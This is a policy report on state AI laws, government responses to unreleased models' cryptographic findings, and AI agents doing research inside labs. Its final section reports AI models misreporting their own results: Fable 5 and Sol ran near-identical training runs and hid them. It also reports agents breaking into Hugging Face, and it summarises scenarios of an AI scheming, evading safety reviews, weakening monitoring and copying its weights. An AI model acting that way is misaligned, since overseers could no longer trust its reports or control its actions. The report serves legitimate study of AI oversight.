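| Brennen | 2025 | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | 109 | 14 (12.8%) | 0 |
| Brennen, plus four later laws | 2026, to early December | at least 113 | at least 17 | 1 (under 1%) |
| MultiState | 2025 | 144 | – | 2 (1.4%) |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 2 (7.4%) |

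The four later laws are the Illinois law, California's Raine law, New York's second chatbot law and New York's toy ban. The full-year total is higher than 113. If states passed laws in the second half of 2026 at the same relative pace as in 2025, the total would be about 143. In that case, the 17 known chatbot laws would be about 12 percent of all AI laws, and the single frontier-model law would be 0.7 percent.

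Brennen counted as many laws on frontier models as on companion chatbots in 2025, but in 2026 there were at least 17 times as many on chatbots. Proposals in 2025 were also fairly even. Chatbots accounted for 3.8 percent of the state bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), and frontier or foundation models for 2.9 percent. The gap opened while frontier models were becoming more capable.

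### Why the counts mislead

The number of laws is a poor measure of their effect. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's count, 27 contained no mandates, 22 applied only to the public sector, and only 28 placed specific mandates on private AI developers or users. The two frontier-model laws make up 1.4 percent of the full list but 7 percent of those 28.

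States may also have more reason to copy a deepfake law than a frontier-model law. Texas can't prosecute someone under Virginia's criminal code, so each state that wants to punish people for making deepfakes needs its own law. But a frontier developer that does business in California must follow California's rules wherever it is based, and there are only a few such companies. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described a "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market. If so, another state gains little by passing its own frontier-model law.

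This explains the gap between deepfake and frontier-model laws better than the gap between chatbot and frontier-model laws. Chatbot companies also operate nationally, and ten other states passed companion laws even though California's first one already applied to the largest companies. Nebraska had both chatbot and frontier-model proposals in 2026 and enacted only the chatbot law. Legislators there may have thought California had dealt with frontier models, but the same reasoning would have applied to chatbots. It seems more likely that they wanted to vote to protect children even if the law duplicated another state's.

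Trackers also disagree about what counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI's figure of 150 for 2025 is close to MultiState's 144 and Brennen's 159, but the National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100, according to Built In. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 27 state laws over three years because it included only those with implications for private AI developers and users. The same two frontier-model laws appear in both the Forum's count and Brennen's, but their share of the Forum's total is more than five times as large.

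Chatbot counts have the same problem. In late August, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed 16 enacted laws, 11 of them from 2026. Brennen had already counted 14 from 2026 two months earlier. The tracker included only laws that explicitly define or target chatbots, whereas Brennen counted "companion-chatbot or similar laws". For 2025, however, the tracker lists five laws, including Utah's on mental health chatbots, and Brennen counts only two. Chatbot laws therefore roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026 by the tracker's count and increased at least sevenfold by Brennen's. Both counts still show far more new chatbot laws than new frontier-model laws in 2026.

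### Federal pressure on the states

Legislators also had to consider which state laws the federal government might override. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and raised the possibility of withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order said the federal government should not override state laws on child safety or data-centre infrastructure. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, notes that the administration cited New York's RAISE Act as one of the laws that justified its plan for a single federal standard.

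A state legislator in early 2026 therefore had good reason to think a chatbot law for children would survive and a frontier-model law might not. Brennen believes the order may have steered states towards child safety, but that the topic would probably have attracted significant attention anyway. He also found that fewer states were passing AI laws, with 29 doing so by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025.

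The order also exempted data centres, which allows a rough comparison. If the exemption were the main reason for the wave of chatbot laws, data-centre laws should have multiplied too. States passed 28 by 1 July 2026 and 27 by the same date in 2025, although the newer laws were more restrictive. The exemption probably made chatbot laws easier to pass, but it can't explain how the wave began, because the lawsuits and the first companion laws came before the order.

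Federal pressure better explains the lack of frontier-model laws. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six states with bills on catastrophic risks from such models: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also required developers to publish child-protection plans. Their sponsors may have included this requirement because child safety is popular or because it is exempt from federal pre-emption. Even so, none of the three states had enacted a frontier-model law by October.

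All three states with frontier-model laws are Democratic, whereas states of both parties passed chatbot laws. This pattern would be consistent with Republican legislators being reluctant to defy a Republican president. If so, the 2026 counts reflect what legislators were willing to pass as well as what worried them. The bills in six states are evidence against the claim that legislators ignored frontier models entirely.

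### The DeepSeek app

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek offers both a free app and the models behind it, so reactions to the two can be compared. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model without sending data to DeepSeek. The app does send users' messages to the company, which stores data in China.

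| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model, including the weights |
| First half of January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its app |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, a model trained to reason at length, including the weights |
| 27 January | The app is the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
| 31 January | Texas bans the app on state government devices |
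| 4 February | Australia bans DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems and devices |
| 10–11 February | New York and Virginia ban the app on state government devices |

Texas acted 36 days after the release of V3 and four days after the app reached the top of the app store. In December, DeepSeek's own tests had put V3 close to the best American models, but no government is known to have banned it in its first four weeks. These dates suggest that attention followed the consumer product, even though the same company made the app and the models, and outsiders could use the models first.

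The comparison has weaknesses. R1 was more capable than V3 and came out only a week before the app's peak, so the model may have caused some of the alarm. On the day the app reached first place, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that DeepSeek had made advanced AI much cheaper. V3 came out the day after Christmas, which may have reduced the attention it received. Some officials also acted before the app became popular. CNBC reported that on 24 January the US Navy told staff not to download, install or use the DeepSeek model "in any capacity".

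The state bans in Texas, New York and Virginia targeted the app. They did not stop companies from offering the downloadable models, and Microsoft and Amazon were hosting R1 on their own cloud services within days of its release. Australia's ban uses the broader term "products", which could include a model that an agency runs itself. A bill by Senator Josh Hawley went much further. It would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, plausibly including the weights.

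Restricting the app but not the models made sense if the concern was data. An official who types a confidential document into the app sends it to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, while an agency that runs R1 on its own computers does not. Texas had already banned TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from state devices in 2022, so it could respond to DeepSeek's app the same way. Officials later examined the models too. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which tested, among other things, how easily attackers could make them follow malicious instructions.

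DeepSeek's app differed from companion chatbots and nudification apps in that the governments that banned it did not point to an identified victim. They acted on a possible harm, and faster than they had on chatbots that parents blamed for their children's deaths. Device bans are much easier to issue than laws because a governor can order them alone, but the case still suggests that rivalry with China can draw attention to a product before it has visibly hurt anyone.

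### Should attention follow present harm?

Legislators could defend their record by saying that attention ought to go where people are being hurt. A grieving parent or a girl with fake nudes circulating at her school needs help now, and legislators can learn from such cases what went wrong. Future harm from frontier models is uncertain, and experts disagree about its likelihood, so rules for it may burden companies without preventing anything. On this view, many chatbot laws and few frontier-model laws are a sign that democracy is working.

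The argument is a persuasive reason to pass chatbot and deepfake laws, but it explains legislators' priorities less well, because the amount of attention does not clearly match the amount of harm. Thirteen lawsuits don't show how many teenagers chatbots have harmed or helped. Sexual deepfakes had been hurting people for years before Congress acted. In all these cases journalists and legislators could identify victims, which would not be possible for a harm spread thinly over many people who don't know its cause.

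Legislators did not have to choose between regulating companion chatbots and regulating frontier models. In Brennen's count, the two states that passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025 were the same two that passed frontier-model laws. Newsom signed California's frontier-model law, SB 53, on 29 September and its companion-chatbot law on 13 October. Smaller legislatures with short sessions and few staff may face a harder trade-off, but Connecticut passed both chatbot rules and whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees in 2026.

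The defence is weakest for harms that could be very large and arrive without smaller warnings. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that killed 5,000 people. The expected toll would be 50 deaths a year, but in most years nobody would die and no parent would testify to legislators. Nobody can reliably calculate such a probability for real models, which is a good reason to be cautious about costly restrictions. It's a weaker objection to rules that make developers look for dangers and report them, since these would help reduce the uncertainty. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois were willing to pass rules of this kind before any catastrophe had happened.

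## Mathematical and cryptographic results from models the public could not use

Several times between July 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published results in mathematics and cryptography from models they had not released to the public. These cases test whether officials respond to knowing about a capability that the public cannot use. The results also differ in fame, difficulty and relevance to national security, which helps to show what officials were responding to.

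### OpenAI's Olympiad model

Contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students, write proofs for six hard problems. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six. According to Wei's post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* gives the score as 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal standard. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had started the project only a few months before the competition.

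OpenAI had built the model for more than mathematics. Wei credited general-purpose advances in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and in letting a model use more computation while working on a problem. These advances could also improve abilities that matter more to governments than Olympiad proofs.

The technology press covered the result within days. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". The article also pointed out that outsiders could hardly run their own tests before then. An official who followed the news therefore knew that the model could write Olympiad proofs but had no way to find out what else it could do.

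### How far internal models are ahead

In AI Frontiers on 28 August 2025, Acharya and Delaney cited the Olympiad model as evidence that the best systems stay inside companies. They argue that this will become more common as models get better at research, because a company whose model speeds up its own work has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. They worry that rivals could steal such a model, or that a flaw in it could spread to the models it helps to build.

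They also see benefits in holding models back. Companies use the time for safety testing, and society could use it as an "adaptation buffer". Cybersecurity firms with early access, for example, could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good model.

Their evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Besides the Olympiad model, they point only to the months that well-known models spend inside their companies, and that delay doesn't show how much better the internal models are. Acharya and Delaney cite a figure that allows a rough conversion, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. If internal models follow the same trend as public ones, a model seven months ahead could handle tasks twice as long, and a model three months ahead could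 handle tasks about a third longer.

The Olympiad allows a more direct comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that leading public models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, did not reach the bronze-medal standard on the same problems. The gap on this test therefore ran from below bronze to gold. It was probably smaller on most other tasks, because OpenAI's team had aimed at this competition and companies tend to announce results where they are furthest ahead. Some of the gap may reflect how much computation OpenAI used on each problem.

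More recent results confirm that there is a gap. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 while testing unreleased models, but they have decided not to publish the exact dates, so outsiders can't work out how long the companies had such abilities before anyone else.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two long-standing hypotheses about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Its central algorithm came from an internal Anthropic model.

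The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as 2, 5 and −7. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. Its textbook method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, so doubling the network multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had produced only improvements too small to lower either exponent, and the two hypotheses state that no algorithm can lower them.

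Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which makes almost no practical difference. For a list of a million numbers, *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> is only about 1.1 percent smaller than *n*<sup>2</sup>, and each step of the new method may take longer.

The result matters because researchers had based much other work on the hypotheses. They had found many "reductions", which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to a problem about triangles in networks, which asks, for each link between two points, whether some third point is connected to both. Researchers took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, since a fast algorithm for it would also solve 3SUM and APSP faster than they thought possible. The model found a fast algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, and the reductions turned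 it into faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems.

The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product has *N*<sup>2</sup> entries, but the triangle problem requires at most about *N*<sup>2</sup>/√*D* of them. Computing those entries one at a time takes *D* multiplications each, or about *N*<sup>2</sup>√*D* in total. Known fast methods compute the whole product in slightly more than *N*<sup>2</sup> steps, but most of those steps go toward entries the problem does not require. The new algorithm uses one of these methods, from 1982, but carries out only the steps that contribute to the required entries. If *D* is small enough, this takes about *N*<sup>2</sup>/*D*<sup>0.063</sup> steps, which is fewer than one step per entry of the full product.

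The discovery was a by-product of work on cryptographic theory. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Instead, in a session with no human input, the model developed an algorithm that makes the problem easier. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement, and they simplified and strengthened it. An internal Anthropic model then proved the main results in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

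Two experts whom Anthropic had chosen were thus the first outsiders to learn of this capability, and everyone else could read about it by October. On 2 December, three US federal agencies said in a joint statement on the NSA website that frontier models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. They did not single out 3SUM, and they mentioned mathematics because of its "real implications" for the systems that secure communications.

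### Weaknesses in cryptography

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Quantum computers may one day solve some of them. The US standards institute, NIST, has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up their adoption.

Better mathematics could weaken encryption even without a quantum computer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that three frontier developers privately told the government they were making faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI were the main two, and Google was less involved. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and eavesdropping, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration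 asked the developers to pause the work.

Most of the known dates of the pauses come from a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. A general warning was available to the public in September, when Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break widely used encryption.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
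|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks begin between the companies and the government, according to VandeHei |
| 9 September | Pimpale publishes his warning |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold, according to one source in The Jerusalem Post |
| November | Google brings its own research close to a standstill |
| 30 November | The Information, a news outlet, reports a pause at OpenAI |
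| 2 December | Three federal agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |

In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also moved up the date for switching their own systems to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

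On the day of the December announcement, eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, supported its call for a faster transition, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price after the announcement.

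Reuters's sources said all three companies had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. The NSA has also proposed rules for future work, according to The Jerusalem Post. Researchers on sensitive projects might need security clearances, the NSA might get a "first look" at important findings, and companies might have to limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If so, they would be the strictest US restrictions on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

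### The argument over slowing research

Intelligence officials wanted a pause because they feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Cryptographers come to trust a system by trying to break it, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their statement, and their own experience supports her argument, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a foreign laboratory with similar models could probably do the same.

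A short pause can still help, because it leaves less for spies to steal while organisations replace vulnerable systems. This is a practical use of the "adaptation buffer" that Acharya and Delaney described. The time gained depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are, which is hard to judge from public information. But a pause may also keep defenders from learning of other weaknesses that a competitor could find.

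The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also objects to the secrecy. As he understands it, people who know the details have promised not to reveal them, so organisations must plan expensive upgrades from hints and rumours. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA as its public voice.

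### Did relevance to security draw the response?

The NSA acted on the cryptographic weaknesses before the public had heard of them, so fame cannot explain its response. The Olympiad result, by contrast, was famous from the day it was announced. Difficulty is not a good explanation either, because the 3SUM hypothesis had withstood decades of research, yet Anthropic was able to publish a complete refutation of it in October, the month its cryptography research reportedly stopped. Both lines of work involved unreleased Anthropic models, and the most obvious difference between them is their bearing on security.

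Cryptographic findings do not always lead to secrecy or a pause. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described findings made with Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public. The findings did not affect any system in use. An outside cryptographer discussed them a day later in the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results, apparently meaning these papers, and remained confident in the standards. The available evidence suggests that officials were most concerned about threats to systems already in use.

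Other features of the case may have mattered too. Officials heard about the weaknesses from the companies, which they had reason to trust. The NSA employs people who can judge such findings, and the government already had replacement standards and an order to adopt them. Officials might have responded more slowly to a security threat that no agency could assess and that had no obvious remedy. Because all these features were present at once, the case can't show which one was decisive.

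The NSA's request still refutes the claim that officials never pay attention to capabilities without a consumer product. Officials spent months on one that the public knew nothing about. Because they did so in private, anyone counting hearings or speeches in September would have missed it. For the same reason, officials' saying little about the Olympiad model is weak evidence that they ignored it. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, public records understate governance attention to frontier capabilities.

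Private attention also has limits. In this case the government relied on companies to report their findings, and few outsiders could check whether the government's response was sensible.

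## AI agents that write code and do research inside laboratories

A company could report the weaknesses in cryptography to an agency because they were specific findings, but its everyday use of AI produces nothing so easy to report. By mid-2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, wrote most of Anthropic's code and did a growing share of the work on experiments at OpenAI. Anthropic sells an agent called Claude Code and OpenAI sells one called Codex, but outsiders can't see which versions the companies run internally or what those versions do.

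### From chatbots to agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes how the company's work changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors. Claude Code, first released in February 2025, could edit whole files. Later agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. This made them useful for research as well as programming, because they could run an experiment, read the result and try again.

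Agents also became able to finish longer tasks. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, collects METR's estimates of the tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The time a person needs for such tasks rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026.

The companies have published several figures on their internal use of agents. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's June post and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. The December 2025 figures come from a talk on OpenAI's online forum.

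| Date | Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Over 92% | Technical staff who use Codex, however much or little |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | About 70% more | Code changes that engineers using Codex get accepted, whatever their size |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | About 4 times | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with AI, compared with having none |
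| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines added to the company's main codebase that it can attribute to Claude |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times | Lines of code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | 3.1 to 1 | Agents' running time in the research organisation, in eight-hour days, per day of human work |

Anthropic's leaders have said that AI writes 90 percent or more of the company's code, but they include scripts and experimental code that never enters the main codebase. The stricter figure, which excludes that code, is 80 percent, up from the low single digits before Claude Code.

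None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it suspects that its staff's estimate of 4 times was also too high. If researchers spent half their time writing code and became eight times faster at it, they would finish their work less than twice as fast overall. The remaining tasks become the bottleneck, as Anthropic has already found with human code review. In OpenAI's ratio, an agent that runs all day and fails counts as much as one that succeeds.

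METR made a more controlled measurement in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task and had no group working without AI, but it suggests that a newer model can noticeably speed up research work, even for people who already have a good one.

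### How internal copies differ from public ones

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, considers how a model used inside a company might differ from the version the company sells. Staff may start using a model before it has its public safeguards, or use a "helpful-only" copy without them.

OpenAI apparently had such a copy in June 2026, when it gave METR access to the final version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version that METR (2026) calls "railfree". This doesn't show that OpenAI's staff used the railfree version in their daily work.

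Internal agents may also have more permissions than the agents customers use. According to Stix and colleagues, internal agents could read a company's secret research, write the code that trains the next model and run that code without a person's approval. The researchers had no public evidence of which permissions companies actually granted. Anthropic has since given an example of such access. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and asked it to investigate. Claude tested settings one at a time and found the cause in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Customers could give Claude access to their own computers, but not to the ones Anthropic uses to train its models.

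Staff may be able to change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request. An employee could, for example, tell an agent to always act in the employee's own interest. At one point, the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 reportedly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could discover the instruction because the chatbot was public.

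Companies can also choose who may use a model. More people can misuse it if everyone has access, but restricting it to a few leaders leaves fewer people who could notice one of them misusing it.

Stix and colleagues think companies have weaker incentives to make internal models safe, because customers won't see the failures. That seems right for failures that harm outsiders. But companies may have a stronger incentive to prevent failures that harm them directly, such as an agent damaging their training systems. OpenAI paused some training in July 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own research systems.

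### How a model could cause harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that centred on testing a model before its public release, because a powerful model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Pre-release tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

Someone could steal the model's weights and use them without the developer's safeguards. Stopping internal use doesn't remove this risk, because the weights still exist. Employees could misuse the model for personal or ideological ends, and a test before public release would come too late to prevent that. Even during training, an agent could also pursue a goal its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

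METR compared AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone deploys a product. It recommended that companies test models before widespread internal use, secure the weights earlier and publish their policies for handling unreleased models. It did not ask them to publish everything, because keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

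Theft and misuse require only a capable model and a person with bad intentions. The two scenarios in *AI Behind Closed Doors* also require AI to do much of the research that produces new AI.

In the first scenario, a company loses control of its research system:

1. The company tells an AI system to improve its AI research, and the system produces real gains.
2. The developers reward this success with more computing power and less supervision.
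3. Safety reviews slow the system down, and it finds that avoiding them helps it succeed. Training reinforces this behaviour.
4. The system starts "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It might weaken the monitoring or influence the models that will replace it.
5. By the time staff notice, they may have copies of the system running throughout the company and be unable to regain control.

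Stix and colleagues argue that scheming is plausible because almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. They also cite controlled experiments in which models schemed, though not competently. But a model with an incentive to avoid oversight won't necessarily do so, and researchers can train against this behaviour. The danger is greatest if that training only teaches the model to hide it.

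The scenario also assumes that research would become too fast for people to check. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. If AI raised this to nine times a year, the company would make a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but the rate would only double, because two years of threefold gains also make a ninefold gain. Tripling the rate would mean gains of 27 times a year and would shorten a year's progress to four months.

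In the other scenario, the AI does what it is told, and the danger comes from the people who control it. An executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to a model far better than anything outside the company. Because the improvements come from software, outsiders see no unusual data centre construction. The group uses the model for persuasion, cyber operations and planning, and might eventually try to seize political power. Capable agents could replace many of the people that past coups needed, any of whom could have refused to take part or exposed the plot.

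A company that kept its best model internal would have to forgo a great deal of revenue or sell weaker models instead. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In 12 interviews, researchers said companies would keep such models internal to preserve their lead, and in 10 they said financial pressure would push companies to release them. One participant predicted that companies would sell cheaper models trained with the help of a better one that they never release.

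### How much AI research AI can do

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test so far. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. That paper's method lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

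Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during their own training, yet they also failed to solve the task fully. This suggests that the difficulty is in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

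Fable 5 and Sol also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely, and their transcripts show they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 barely mentioned the extra runs in its report, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The behavior falls short of the long-term scheming in Apollo Research's scenario, but people still have to check an agent's research carefully, which makes automating research less valuable, and more dangerous if done carelessly.

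AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar evidence from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors rejected both results.

Agents do much better when someone else has defined the goal and the agents can measure their progress. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

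Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model well with a weaker one supervising it. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, and their computing cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

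Research judgement is improving more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the suggestions of the best November 2025 model better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64 percent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

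In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still works under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

This evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research but can't yet do it alone. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, so Apollo Research's loss-of-control scenario could not fully happen today. That may change. Epoch AI tested only one innovation, and the newer models it tested already did better, though they had seen the answer. Anthropic also notes that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which are the kind of work agents do well. METR's concerns about theft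 and misuse apply whether or not AI can do research alone.

### When officials took an interest

The British government was interested in automating AI research by August 2024, when Epoch AI published interviews with AI researchers. UK AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* states that the institute, a government body, funded the work. The researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected coding to be automated before the generation of ideas, which is what happened. The government set up the institute in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, so interest in a consumer product may have led to an office that later studied something else.

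Official texts on rules for AI companies followed in 2025:

| Date | Text | Relevance to internal agents |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Third draft of the EU's code of practice | Names the ability to do AI research as a possible source of systemic risk |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53, signed into law | Explicitly addresses risks from internal use |
| 29 September 2025 | Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress | Calls for tests for scheming and loss of control |
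| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, signed into law | Explicitly addresses risks from internal use |

The EU draft, which Stix and colleagues cite in their April 2025 report, is the earliest of these texts. The American entries come from Kwon and Casper, who found that the federal bill would be enforceable only once a company released a system externally. The list of laws and drafts shows that some officials were writing rules that covered internal use before the companies published detailed figures about it, but not how much time legislators spent on the subject in hearings or speeches.

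Those figures came with requests for more government attention. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said there were early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It warned that policymakers had "limited visibility" into this and proposed regular outside assessments, including of highly capable internal deployments. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

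Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* two days later. Fortune (2026) called the post viral and reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. In the post, Anthropic more cautiously said that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and that it would expect to slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the post popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media. Anthropic attracted this attention with statistics about its own work rather than a new product.

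### Why there wasn't more attention

State legislators passed far more laws on companion chatbots in 2026 than on frontier models, and the frontier-model laws cover internal agents as one subject among several. This is partly because outsiders see little of how companies use these agents. Officials who followed the news could know that companies used AI to build AI. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, and in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. But only the companies could say which versions they used, what permissions those versions had and how often those versions caused trouble.

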